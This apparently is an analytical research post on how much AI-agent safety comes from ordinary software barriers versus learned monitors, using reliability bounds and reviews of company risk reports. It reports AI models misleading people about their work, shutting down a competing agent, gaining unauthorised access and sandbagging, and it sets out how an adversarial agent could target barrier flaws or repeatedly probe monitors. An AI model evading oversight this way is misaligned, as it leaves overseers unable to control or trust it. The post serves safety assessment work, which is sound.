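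### A channel that may be perfect

Sizewell B has two systems, or channels, that can each shut down the reactor alone. The primary channel has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults, so it was required to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary channel is hard-wired and much simpler, and someone might reasonably claim that its design has no faults. In *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby (2012) worked out what an assessor can conclude about such a pair.

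Let *m* be the chance that the complex channel misses a randomly selected demand. Let *b* be the chance that the simple channel is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. (So *b* is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability of having no dangerous fault.) Then

chance that both fail ≤ *m* × *b*

Two ordinary channels tend to fail on the same hard demands, so an assessor can't multiply their failure rates to get the chance that both fail. Littlewood and Rushby avoid this problem by asking whether the simple channel has any fault at all, rather than whether it fails on a particular demand. The answer is the same for every demand, so a miss by the complex channel is no evidence about it. They also make the worst-case assumption that a faulty simple channel fails every time the complex one does.

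Suppose 100 shops each have their own proxy and monitor, and one of the proxies has a flaw. Each shop faces 100 attempts to reach a forbidden host, and each monitor misses 17% of them. The 99 perfect proxies stop every attempt. At the remaining shop, the monitor stops 83 attempts, and the flawed proxy lets through at most the other 17. At most 17 of the 10,000 attempts therefore succeed, which is a rate of 0.17 × 0.01. This calculation doesn't assume that the monitor and the flawed proxy fail independently.

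Perfection in this sense requires more than a proof of correctness, because the specification used in the proof may be wrong. Anthropic's custom proxy was imperfect because it let a user's files out even though it followed its rule. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of *b* between one in 100 and one in 10,000 credible for simple, thoroughly analysed channels.

Nobody knows *m* and *b* exactly, and doubts about them may be linked. Suppose the same team set up both of the shop's safeguards, and the owners think it equally likely that the team did or didn't understand how data can leave the shop. If it did, *m* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.01; if it didn't, *m* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.19. The average values are 0.2 and 0.1, which multiply to 0.02. But the average of the two products is (0.001 + 0.057) / 2 = 0.029, which is 45% higher.

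Littlewood and Rushby's remedy is to set aside a probability *C* that something common to both channels is wrong, and to treat the system as certain to fail in that case. The bound becomes

*C* + *m* × *b*

With *C* = 1/100,000, *m* = 1/1,000 and *b* = 1/100, the total is about 2 in 100,000, and half of it is *C*. Better channels can't bring the total below *C*. *SAGE* (2026), a framework for layered guardrails on generative AI, derives the same kind of limit. Even with extra layers, the joint miss rate can't be shown to be lower than the probability of a common cause.

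In 2005, two engines on an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe for lack of fuel, although other tanks held plenty. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one the system had rated healthier could not send commands to the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby trace both problems to a common cause, a mistaken idea of what counted as a healthy computer.

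An assessor who prefers to state confidence levels can use Littlewood and Povyakalo's rule, "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Someone who is 95% confident that *m* is below one in 10,000, and 90% confident that *b* is too, can be 85% confident that the pair fails less than once in 100 million demands.

All of these results concern a randomly selected demand and require that a fault in the simple channel doesn't influence which demands arrive. That is reasonable at a power station, where a bug doesn't affect which pipes burst. But an agent that discovers the flaw at the hundredth shop can direct all its attempts there and look for ones that the monitor also misses. In the worst case, all 100 attempts succeed, and the bound rises from *m* × *b* to *b*, or from 0.17% to 1%. The agent gains nothing at the other 99 shops, whose proxies have no fault.

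A nearly perfect channel doesn't have this advantage. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, extend the argument to "quasi-perfect" channels, which may have faults but fail so rarely that they are practically as good as perfect ones. This is useful for a reactor, but a low failure rate may give no extra protection against an agent that searches for faults.

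### A model with three numbers

The bound also applies only to attempts that the simple channel can stop. The shop's proxy does nothing about a hidden bug in the refund code, so the owners need to consider coverage, which is the share of harmful routes, weighted by expected harm, that a safeguard can block.

Call all the shop's ordinary safeguards together the barrier. The following model is illustrative, and only its third number comes from a measurement:

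- Coverage *c* = 0.9. The barrier is able to block routes that account for 90% of the expected harm.
- The barrier's chance of a usable flaw *b* = 0.01. If there is a flaw, the barrier stops nothing.
- The monitor's miss rate *m* = 0.17, on every route.

The value of *m* comes from Anthropic, which reports that the approval classifier in Claude Code catches about 83% of overeager actions. Anthropic tuned the classifier to catch such actions and honest mistakes, so the 17% it misses does not measure how often it would miss deliberate subversion.

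With the barrier alone, the harm that gets through comes from routes it doesn't cover and from covered routes when it has a flaw:

(1 − *c*) + *c* × *b* = 0.1 + 0.009 = 0.109

The monitor alone leaves 0.17 of the original risk. The ordinary software and the monitor together leave 0.109 × 0.17 = 0.0185, so the shop has removed about 98% of its risk.

The obvious way to divide the credit is in percentage points, but the answer depends on which safeguard the owners count first:

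| Order of counting | Points removed by the barrier | Points removed by the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier first | 89 | 9 |
| Monitor first | 15 | 83 |
| Average of both orders | 52 | 46 |

The barrier and the monitor would stop most of the same attempts, and whichever the owners count first gets the credit for those. A company that wants to stress its engineering can therefore count the barrier first and truthfully claim 89 points for it, while a company selling monitors can count it second and say, also truthfully, that it adds only 15. Averaging each safeguard's credit over both orders gives its Shapley value, a fair compromise from game theory, but that average doesn't describe any change the shop could actually make.

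Another way is to compare factors. The barrier divides the risk by 9.2 and the monitor divides it by 5.9, so together they divide it by 54. These factors are the same in either order. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so each safeguard can have a share:

log 9.2 / log 54 ≈ 56%

On this scale, slightly more than half of the risk reduction comes from ordinary software. But of the 0.0185 risk that remains, 0.1 × 0.17 = 0.017, or about 92%, is on routes that the barrier doesn't cover, where the monitor is the only safeguard.

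The two safeguards also fail in different ways, which the average doesn't show. The shop's remaining risk is 0.017 if the barrier has no flaw (a 99% chance) and 0.17 if it has one (a 1% chance). The monitor's misses are frequent and spread out, while a flaw in the barrier is unlikely but exposes everything at once. If a thousand shops use the same proxy, a flaw in it will expose them all together.

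Giving the risk with each safeguard removed may be more useful for a safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby ask how much assurance "credit" a case takes for its AI components. At the strict end of their spectrum it takes none, and the shop could claim only that its barrier leaves 10.9% of the original risk. The claim of 1.85% depends on taking full credit for the monitor's measured rate. An insurer who saw both figures would know how much of the claimed reduction depends on trusting a trained model. A log should be assessed the same way, since much of its apparent benefit may come from the monitor that reads it.

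### What moves the answer

Coverage is the hardest of the three numbers to justify. Ordinary software can prevent five of the nine harms considered for the shop agent, but that count gives a deleted folder the same weight as a year of fraudulent refunds. The owners need to estimate the expected harm from each route. If they expect unguarded losses of $90,000 a year on covered routes and $10,000 from sabotaged code, *c* is 0.9. If an expert then persuades them that sabotage would cost $90,000, *c* falls to 0.5, even though the software hasn't changed.

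Each problem must also count only once. For example, a permitted host that accepts uploads could count as a flaw in the barrier or as a route the barrier doesn't cover. This model treats it as an uncovered route and reserves *b* for cases where the software fails to enforce its rules.

The table changes one input at a time.

| Change | Risk left by the barrier alone | Risk left by both | Barrier's share on the log scale |
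|---|---|---|---|
| None (*c* = 0.9, *b* = 0.01, *m* = 0.17) | 10.9% | 1.85% | 56% |
| Coverage falls to 0.5 | 50.5% | 8.6% | 28% |
| Coverage rises to 0.95 | 6.0% | 1.0% | 61% |
| Chance of a usable flaw rises to 0.5 | 55% | 9.4% | 25% |
| Barrier is certainly perfect (*b* = 0) | 10% | 1.7% | 57% |
| Monitor's miss rate halves to 0.085 | 10.9% | 0.93% | 47% |

Proving the barrier perfect would reduce the remaining risk only from 1.85% to 1.7%, because the barrier's flaws account for little of that risk. Covering half of the uncovered routes, or halving the monitor's miss rate, would reduce it far more. But this comparison assumes that *b* is already 0.01. For a barrier that rests on an ordinary Linux kernel and faces a capable attacker, even 0.5 may be optimistic. Lowering *b* from 0.5 to 0.01 would cut the remaining risk to a fifth, so verification is much more valuable for a barrier that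 nobody has good reason to trust than for one that is already sound.

The last row shows why a high share for ordinary software is a poor goal. Halving the monitor's miss rate makes the shop safer but lowers the barrier's share of the risk reduction, and the owners could raise that share to 100% by switching the monitor off.

So far, the agent's choice of route has not depended on the safeguards. If a harmful agent always picks a route that the barrier doesn't cover, and does just as much damage there, the barrier contributes nothing and 17% of the risk remains, more than nine times the original figure. If the agent redirects only half of the attempts that the barrier would have blocked, about 9.4% remains.

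These figures may be too pessimistic, because the routes left open may be worth less to the agent. An agent that can't send out the customer table might plant a bug instead, and reviewers would have more time to find it. A barrier that forces an agent onto slower or less harmful routes reduces risk even if it doesn't reduce the number of attempts. The three-number model leaves out this effect. To include it, the owners would have to estimate how much harm the agent could still do if it knew exactly what the barrier blocked.

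### How often a monitor misses

The 17% figure comes from only 52 actions, so sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 30%. The result depends even more on the kind of test. When Anthropic ran the classifier on 1,000 artificial attempts to send out sensitive data, many of them obfuscated, it missed 5.7%.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into recorded coding sessions. According to Anthropic, the classifier at first missed 12% of them. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public, and the miss rate fell to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the improved version caught about half of those the original had missed, but missed about 2% of those the original had caught.

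At the other extreme, besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test on 128 requests for routine jobs, such as cleaning up old branches or restarting a service. The test varied how specific the request was, how much damage a mistake could do and how risky the job was. The classifier missed 70% of the actions that it should have blocked. This figure is less reliable than a count of stolen files would be, because another AI model did most of the labelling, with some human checks, and whether an agent has exceeded a vague request is partly a matter of opinion. It is still hard to reconcile with 17%, unless the classifier handles ambiguity worst, which is also what Anthropic found when it examined the classifier's misses.

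| Test of the classifier | Miss rate | Barrier's log share with this *m* |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial attempts to send out data | 5.7% | 44% |
| Apollo's attacks, after the improvements | 7% | 45% |
| Dangerous commands from the study with paid testers | 11% | 50% |
| Overeager actions from real sessions | 17% | 56% |
| Ambiguous routine jobs (besthub.dev) | 70% | 86% |

The tests used different versions of the classifier, so the rows differ in more than the kind of harm. Even so, someone could get almost any figure between 44% and 86% for the importance of ordinary software by choosing the test that gave the answer they wanted.

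A monitor's miss rate also depends on how its developer configures it. Anthropic's classifier has a fast filter that checks every action and a slower stage that re-examines whatever the filter flags. The filter alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions and blocked 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the slower stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. Anthropic accepted more misses in exchange for fewer interruptions, but an organization with more to lose might tolerate more interruptions to catch more overeager actions.

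Besthub.dev also reports that the miss rate rose to 81% when the test included harmful actions that never reached the classifier. A monitor, like a barrier, has limited coverage. Auto mode lets most edits inside the project skip the classifier, and the refund bug is one of them. If all the harm on the shop's uncovered routes came from such edits, *m* would be 1 on those routes, and the two safeguards together would leave

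0.1 × 1 + 0.009 × 0.17 ≈ 0.102

This is more than five times the original estimate of 0.0185 and hardly better than the barrier alone. The shop would need a different monitor or a careful human reviewer for those edits.

The miss rate also depends on how many times an attacker tries. Anthropic reports results from a benchmark of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. Single attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time. After 100 attempts, with the attacker adapting between them, the success rate was 5% to 6%. These figures measure how well the agent resists manipulation, not how well a monitor catches it, but they show that the rate for single attempts is a poor guide to the risk from a persistent attacker. If the attempts had been independent, the rate after 100 would have been 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5%. The lower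 observed rate suggests that nearly every attempt failed against some targets, while others were easier to attack.

A monitor that misses 17% of attempts can tolerate far fewer repeated attempts. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one did would be 43% after three attempts and 98% after 20. Claude Code hands control back to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. This limit is a counter that engineers can verify like other ordinary software, but its only purpose is to make the learned classifier's miss rate matter less. It therefore isn't obvious whether to credit the resulting risk reduction to the barrier or the monitor.

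### Whether they fail on the same attempts

Multiplying 0.109 by 0.17 assumed that the monitor does equally well on everything the barrier lets through. Dung and Mai (2025) show in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* how much such an assumption can matter. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail in one case in ten billion if their failures were independent, but in one case in ten if they always failed together.

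In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured where some real safeguards fall between these extremes. The test set had 1,119 agent actions, 560 of them harmful enough to block. One safeguard was a set of 174 hand-written rules that search each action's text for dangerous patterns. The others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair | Each misses alone | Both miss, if independent | Both actually miss |
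|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

Yang converts such results into an effective number of layers by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. Two independent layers score 2. The rules with one judge scored about 2.1, while the two judges scored 1.3, so the second judge added about a third as much as an independent layer would. Using a judge from a different company made little difference.

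On the log scale, a safeguard's share of the credit can depend on the order of installation. If the owners install the two judges one after the other, the first divides the risk by 9.5 and the second by only 2. The first gets 76% of the credit, although the judges are equally good and would swap shares if the order were reversed. The shares are the same in either order only if each safeguard reduces the risk by the same factor whether or not the other is present.

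Improving one safeguard may not reduce the overall risk. Yang added rules for cloud services, which cut the rules' own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a human as misses. But the number of harmful actions that got past both the rules and any three of the judges stayed the same, because the judges already caught nearly everything that the new rules caught. A safety case that counted the improvement in the rules as a benefit to the shop would therefore overstate the shop's safety.

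The results favour combining ordinary software with learned monitors over adding more monitors, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears. Yang found no detectable link between the rules' and the judges' misses, but could not establish that they were independent. On dangerous commands collected by another team, the rules and judges scored only about halfway between complete overlap and independence. On cloud and identity tasks, which the rules were not written for, the rules missed 52.9% of harmful actions, so being independent of the judges would be little use there.

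No attacker adapted to the safeguards in these tests, and rules that search text are easier to evade than a proxy. The figures don't establish how a sandbox and a monitor would fail together. Even human review can share weaknesses with a learned monitor, as it did in Anthropic's study with paid testers.

The overlap between monitors may also grow. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that different models' errors become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it. In one cited experiment, which used programs written by twelve models, a majority vote among five programs improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently. If this trend continues, a second monitor will help less with each generation of models, and the shop will have more reason to extend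 its barrier.

### A bound that doesn't assume independence

If nobody knows how failures are related, a cautious assessor can assume the worst relationship that fits the measurements. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a method that can check an agent while it runs.

Many rules depend on a judgement that is sometimes wrong, such as whether a file contains personal data. A guard that rounds each judgement to yes or no discards information. Suppose a classifier gives one message a 45% chance of containing company secrets and another a 25% chance. A guard that ignores anything under 50% would treat both as harmless, but the chance that at least one contains secrets is 59% if the two are independent, and it could be as high as 70%.

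Solko-Breslin and colleagues keep the probabilities and follow them through the agent's actions. In their example, an agent prepares a file for an outside supplier:

1. It removes sensitive material from file A, which has a 90% chance of containing some. The redaction tool fails 10% of the time.
2. It combines the result with file B, which has a 20% chance of being sensitive.
3. It copies the combined file and tries to send it out.

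The final file is sensitive if file B was sensitive, or if file A was sensitive and the redaction failed. If all of these are independent, the probability is

0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 − (0.9 × 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.272

In the worst case, the redaction tool fails only on files that really are sensitive, perhaps because file A contains a type of data that the tool never recognises. The chance that file A is sensitive and the redaction fails is then 0.1 instead of 0.09. The worst case also has no overlap between this problem and a sensitive file B, so the two probabilities simply add up:

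0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3

A company that blocks anything with a risk of 30% or more would block this file under the worst-case calculation, but would send the file if it assumed independence. The two calculations can differ by much more. If a redaction tool fails 10% of the time and an agent runs it twice on one file, assuming independence gives a 1% chance that both runs fail, but a tool that missed a customer's name the first time will probably miss it again.

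These worst cases follow from two limits called Fréchet bounds. The chance that two events both happen is at most the smaller of their probabilities, and the chance that at least one happens is at most their sum. For longer chains of actions, finding the exact worst case requires searching every combination of the uncertain facts, and the number of combinations doubles with each new fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore solve a simpler problem that tracks only single facts and pairs of facts. They prove that its answer is never lower than the true worst case, so the only mistake the approximation can introduce is blocking a safe action.

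The method was tested on short recorded runs with randomly generated error rates. It blocked every run whose worst-case risk exceeded the chosen limit, with almost no unnecessary blocks, and took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average. A simulation that assumed independence blocked between 60% and 92% of the same runs. The test measured the method against the worst case rather than actual leaks, so it shows that the approximation is accurate but not how often the worst case happens.

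The bound can become useless on long runs. If an agent merges ten files, each with a 10% chance of being sensitive, the worst-case probability that the result is sensitive is 100%, compared with 65% if the files are independent. A guard that used the bound would block everything. An agent that writes its own programs is also hard to track, because somebody has to describe in advance what each tool does to the data.

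Solko-Breslin and colleagues' most important assumption is that an attacker can control what the agent does and know every tool's failure rate, but cannot change those rates. If an agent can find data that the redaction tool always misses, the 10% figure is no longer valid, and neither is anything calculated from it. Littlewood and Rushby's *m* has the same weakness. The code that computes the bound is ordinary software and has been proved sound, but the result is only as reliable as the tests of the learned parts.

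The shop's model also assumed independence, so the two limits are useful there too. Suppose first that the monitor misses 17% of harm on covered routes and 17% on uncovered ones, but misses everything that comes through a usable flaw in the barrier. The covered routes then contribute 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 instead of 0.0015, and the remaining risk rises from 0.0185 to 0.026. This is the greatest possible overlap between the barrier's flaws and the monitor's misses, but it adds less than one percentage point because flaws in the barrier are rare.

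Now suppose that the owners know only the monitor's overall miss rate. The barrier lets through 0.109 of the total harm and the monitor misses 0.17 of the total, so the share that gets past both could be as large as the smaller number, 0.109. That would happen if the monitor caught 93% of the harm that the barrier also stops and none of the rest. The monitor would then add nothing to the barrier, even though it would still catch 83% of the harm overall.

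A monitor could plausibly behave this way, since connections to strange hosts are easier to recognise than subtle bugs. The owners can check by testing the monitor separately on the routes that the barrier doesn't cover. If it misses 17% there too, the worst case falls from 0.109 to 0.026 without any change to the safeguards.

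## How much do published safety cases and risk reports rest on each?

To repeat the shop's calculation for a real AI company, an outsider would need that company's figures for coverage, flaws and misses. Those figures are most likely to be in the documents that companies publish to argue that their models are safe enough to use.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. Its section on misalignment resembles a safety case, with numbered claims that lead to an overall rating. METR reviewed that section in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The same month, Google published a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, and the blogger thezvi went through them at length in *Gemini 4 Argon*. OpenAI's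 *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes how the company decides whether a model may move from training to internal use and then to public release.

| Document | Main claim | Ordinary software | Learned monitors | Evidence and figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, November | Combined protections must be sufficient for a model's abilities and access | Sandboxes, virtual machines and network perimeters, with no live internet during training | Cover all internal deployments that use tools, and most other deployments | Attacks on the containment by OpenAI's strongest models; a stopping time of 35 seconds |
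| Jurkovic and colleagues, October | Risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited | Not the main reason | Not the main reason, and weaker than public evidence suggested | Anthropic's internal version of its report; a verbal rating |
| Google, October | Red-team results met the launch thresholds, though Google can't rule out that Argon reached some danger levels | None among the main points in thezvi's account | Monitoring of the model's written reasoning | Many test scores |
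| Anthropic, August | Risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low | Sandboxing in training, tests and internal use | Automated review of transcripts afterwards; classifiers that block actions | Tests of the monitoring; grades such as "likely" and "somewhat likely" |

Google's documents contain many numbers, but thezvi complains that there was often no way to tell what a score meant. Argon's reasoning is readable by default, which helps a monitor, but Argon can often defeat that kind of monitoring when it has an incentive to, though it then performs somewhat worse on hard tasks. The importance of that finding depends on how much Google's case relies on such monitoring.

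### Where the safeguards enter Anthropic's argument

Anthropic's argument has eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning roughly that they probably couldn't do serious harm unnoticed. The next claims are about what the models are inclined to do. Anthropic expects little harm from the misalignment it knows about, or from unknown misalignment that appears only in some contexts. It considers severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive "very unlikely".

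Anthropic turns to safeguards when it considers what would happen if a model did try to cause a catastrophe. It says the harm is "likely to be mitigated" if the misalignment is known or appears only in some contexts, and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" if it is unknown and pervasive. The last two claims are that Anthropic has considered enough kinds of threat, and that there is little risk that someone deliberately made a model misaligned.

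AI control is meant for unknown, pervasive misalignment, where the developer is relying on a model that would do harm whenever it could. Anthropic gives its safeguards their weakest grade in this case. That claim takes up less than a page, while the argument that this kind of misalignment is very unlikely to exist takes about twelve. Page counts are a crude measure, but these suggest that Anthropic relies much more on the model not being misaligned in this way than on being able to contain it if it were.

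Anthropic also treats reversible and irreversible threats separately. This distinction matters for judging how much the case relies on each safeguard, because reading transcripts afterwards helps only with reversible threats. Anthropic spends about six pages on most reversible threats from internal use and about two on irreversible ones. The appendix on safeguards similarly spends about six pages on monitoring after the event, while the entries for sandboxing, code review, blocking classifiers and the security of the model's weights all begin on the next two pages.

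One of those entries covers both sandboxing and blocking classifiers in internal deployments. Grouping them makes sense because both can stop an action, but an assessor has to separate them to work out how much of the protection could be verified by engineers.

Neither does much about a third threat, deliberately poor work spread thinly over many tasks, which Anthropic calls diffuse sandbagging. Anthropic says catastrophic harm from this is also likely to be mitigated, but it is hard to credit a sandbox for that.

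Safeguards also have to be switched on. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, the August report discloses a case in which agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions, so neither kind of safeguard covered them.

### METR's reason for agreeing

According to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low" in August, after deliberately extreme tests in which Mythos 5 misled people about the quality of its work and, in one experiment, shut down a competing agent.

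Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. But they thought so mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

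METR describes its review as relatively lightweight. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they didn't test any sandbox or monitor themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its own conclusions.

If METR is right, the question of how much risk reduction comes from ordinary software and how much from learned monitors has a surprising answer, which is that most of it comes from neither. Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model is able to cause a catastrophe, a 5% chance that such a model would try, and a 40% chance that the safeguards would then fail. The risk is

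0.01 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.0002

or one in 5,000. On the log scale, the model's limited ability accounts for 54% of the reduction, its good behaviour for 35%, and all the sandboxes, permissions, logs and monitors together for 11%. A company could measure the division within that 11% perfectly and still have explained very little of why its model is safe.

If a more capable model is certainly able to cause a catastrophe, and nothing else changes, the risk rises a hundredfold to one in 50. To bring it back to one in 5,000 through safeguards alone, the company would have to cut the safeguards' chance of failing from 40% to 0.4%. The lowest miss rate for Claude Code's classifier in any of Anthropic's tests was 5.7%.

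This may not be far off. METR had much more access to Anthropic's data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), and again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. But it found it plausible that Anthropic's models of mid-July had already crossed the early warning threshold for automating AI research. Crossing that threshold wouldn't refute the argument from limited ability, because the threshold doesn't measure the ability to do harm covertly, but it does suggest that the argument won't hold for long. By August, the argument was already in doubt for one of OpenAI's models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming Astra model might meet its "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks.

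Monitoring can stop harm, but it also supplies much of the evidence that a model behaves well, which the multiplication doesn't show. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because the model had been in use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) later disclosed that an early version of the same model had gained unauthorised access to an outside system during a test in January, which nobody noticed until August. This happened in a test, not in ordinary use, so METR's reasoning may still have been sound, but the absence of reported incidents is weaker evidence if the people monitoring a model can miss a break-in for seven months.

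### OpenAI's shifting mixture

OpenAI describes four layers of protection and says it relies on different ones at different stages. During training, when it knows least about a model's alignment, it relies more on sandboxing and monitoring. As the model gets more access, alignment and system-level controls become more important.

The training stage therefore has the strongest controls built from ordinary software. OpenAI now trains its frontier models with no live internet access. Network and cloud perimeters around the sandboxes and virtual machines cut off the whole cluster. Code can enforce a rule that no connection from the cluster reaches the internet, and an outsider could check it. This rule is much simpler than one that lets agents use a single complicated package service.

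As evidence, OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continuously try to reach the internet, escape the boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. This is a more demanding test than its sandbox faced before July. To derive a bound from the results, a reader would need to know the number of attempts, how much compute each attacker could use, and how many attempts succeeded.

OpenAI's stopping time is one of the few figures in these documents that clearly describes ordinary software. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on the November post, OpenAI can stop a model's output in research workloads within 35 seconds of an instruction. Work also stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Engineers can test a claim like this as often as they want. But the 35 seconds begin when someone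 gives the instruction, and on July 19 the first shutdowns came five and a half hours after the alert. An automatic stop removes that delay for connections to the internet, but not for harms that a person or a learned monitor has to recognise first.

OpenAI's evidence for its monitors is harder to use. Its account of models that work for long periods describes a test of a new monitor that could pause a session and alert the user. OpenAI replayed a small set of internal sessions in which a model had taken misaligned actions. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be of low severity. That is encouraging, particularly the low severity, but it doesn't provide a miss rate, and the sessions came from cases that OpenAI already knew about.

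Once employees or customers use a model on their own computers, it can no longer be fully isolated. OpenAI then gives more weight to alignment, which nobody can verify by conventional methods, and to system-level controls, which can include both permission checks and classifiers. So the safety case probably rests less on ordinary software just as the model gains access to things worth protecting. OpenAI concluded from what happened in July that it should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

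### What the 2024 sketches left blank

Anthropic expected the argument from limited ability to eventually stop working. In 2024, it published three sketches of safety cases for future models, and began by calling that argument probably the cleanest for the models of the time. In the sketches, the developer can no longer use the argument and can't rule out that the model would sabotage the company's work, hide its abilities in tests or undermine oversight.

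The first sketch relies on finding signs of harmful plans in the model's internal activity. The third examines whether training could have given the model a reason to be harmful. The second is about AI control, and it divides the risk into two factors:

P(misaligned and catastrophe) = P(misaligned) × P(catastrophe | misaligned)

The control sketch assumes the first factor is as large as it could be and tries to bound the second, whereas most people would try to show that the first is small.

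In one version, a weaker model that the developer trusts reads every response and labels it "Safe", "Unsure" or "Likely Malign". The system refuses to go on with unsure responses, and people investigate the likely malign ones. The developer tests the monitor beforehand against a model trained to get harmful responses past it. The hoped-for result is that a harmful model couldn't have more than an X% chance of doing something consequential without a Y% chance of raising an alarm. Conventional restrictions play a smaller part, mainly a list of the uses the developer permits, such as writing code or answering questions in the company's chat. Even in a case built on control, then, most of the weight falls on a trained model and on tests of it. (Other researchers have since published sketches of control safety cases, which also depend heavily on tests of this kind.)

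Anthropic never gave values for the probabilities X and Y, which it said would have to come from later evidence. It also said that none of the three sketches fully dealt with the risk of sabotage. Its risk report two years later is based on real models and monitoring, but the main claims are still expressed in words such as "unlikely" and "low".

### The criticism from safety engineering

This looks like the wrong order of work to engineers from aviation or nuclear power, who would set a tolerable rate for each hazard first. METR's review found that the case for low risk didn't depend mainly on guards, which gives some support to Bloomfield and Rushby's complaint that companies neglect strongly assured guards.

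*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) systematically compares the frameworks of twelve companies, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in high-risk industries. The criteria cover how each company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs that process. The scores measure what the frameworks commit each company to do, so they may not reflect the quality of its actual sandbox.

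Anthropic's 2024 sketches reply in part that a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world is probably infeasible, and that it was too early to choose a risk threshold. The first point is surely right, but safety engineers ask only for a bound and the grounds for believing it, which the sketches also describe as the ideal. The second point was reasonable in 2024, for models that didn't exist yet, but it is a weaker defence for a report about models already in use.

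A better reply is that established methods offer no ready way to deal with a general-purpose agent, as Bloomfield and Rushby admit. Companies have also adopted some of the methods. OpenAI now requires safety cases. Google DeepMind (2025) reviews a safety case before launching a model that reaches certain danger levels, and has said it is extending this to large internal deployments of models that could speed up AI research. Anthropic's report lists defeaters for its own argument, such as models having stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes, or recognising tests more often. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which may well have found real mistakes, but a regulator in another industry would hardly count that review as independent.

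### Disclosures that would settle the shares

None of these companies appears to have published how much of its risk reduction comes from ordinary software and how much from learned monitors. The closest is an earlier pilot report on Claude Opus 4, in which Anthropic (2025) assessed possible pathways to catastrophe one by one. For each, it stated how much reassurance came from the model's abilities, from its goals and values, from Anthropic's ability to detect and respond to dangerous behaviour, or from something specific to the pathway. For instance, it found some of its evidence strongly reassuring about harms that would take long, reliable work while evading detection, but less so about one-off actions.

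That layout would need only a small change. "Detect and respond" mixes the log with the model that reads it, and a sandbox that blocks an action without detecting anything has no obvious place except among the pathway-specific factors. With separate entries for ordinary software and learned monitors, and the following details, an outsider could estimate the shares:

- **Risk with each safeguard removed.** For every pathway, the company would estimate the risk with all its safeguards, without the ordinary software, and without the monitors. It would repeat the estimate on the assumption that the model is fully capable of causing the harm.
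- **Coverage in practice.** This means the proportion of agents, and of their actions, that actually run inside each sandbox and under each monitor. Exemptions belong here, including the unmonitored agents that Anthropic disclosed.
- **The trusted base of each boundary.** An assessor needs the exact rule it enforces, the software it depends on, and which parts anyone has proved, tested or merely configured.
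- **All attempts to break the boundary.** The figures should include the successful attempts, the model that made them and its budget.
- **Miss rates by type of harm.** The number of test cases and the rate of false alarms are necessary too.
- **Joint failures.** The company would test the monitor separately on actions that the ordinary software lets through.
- **Time to stop.** This would run from the harmful action to the moment it ended, and include the time people took to decide.

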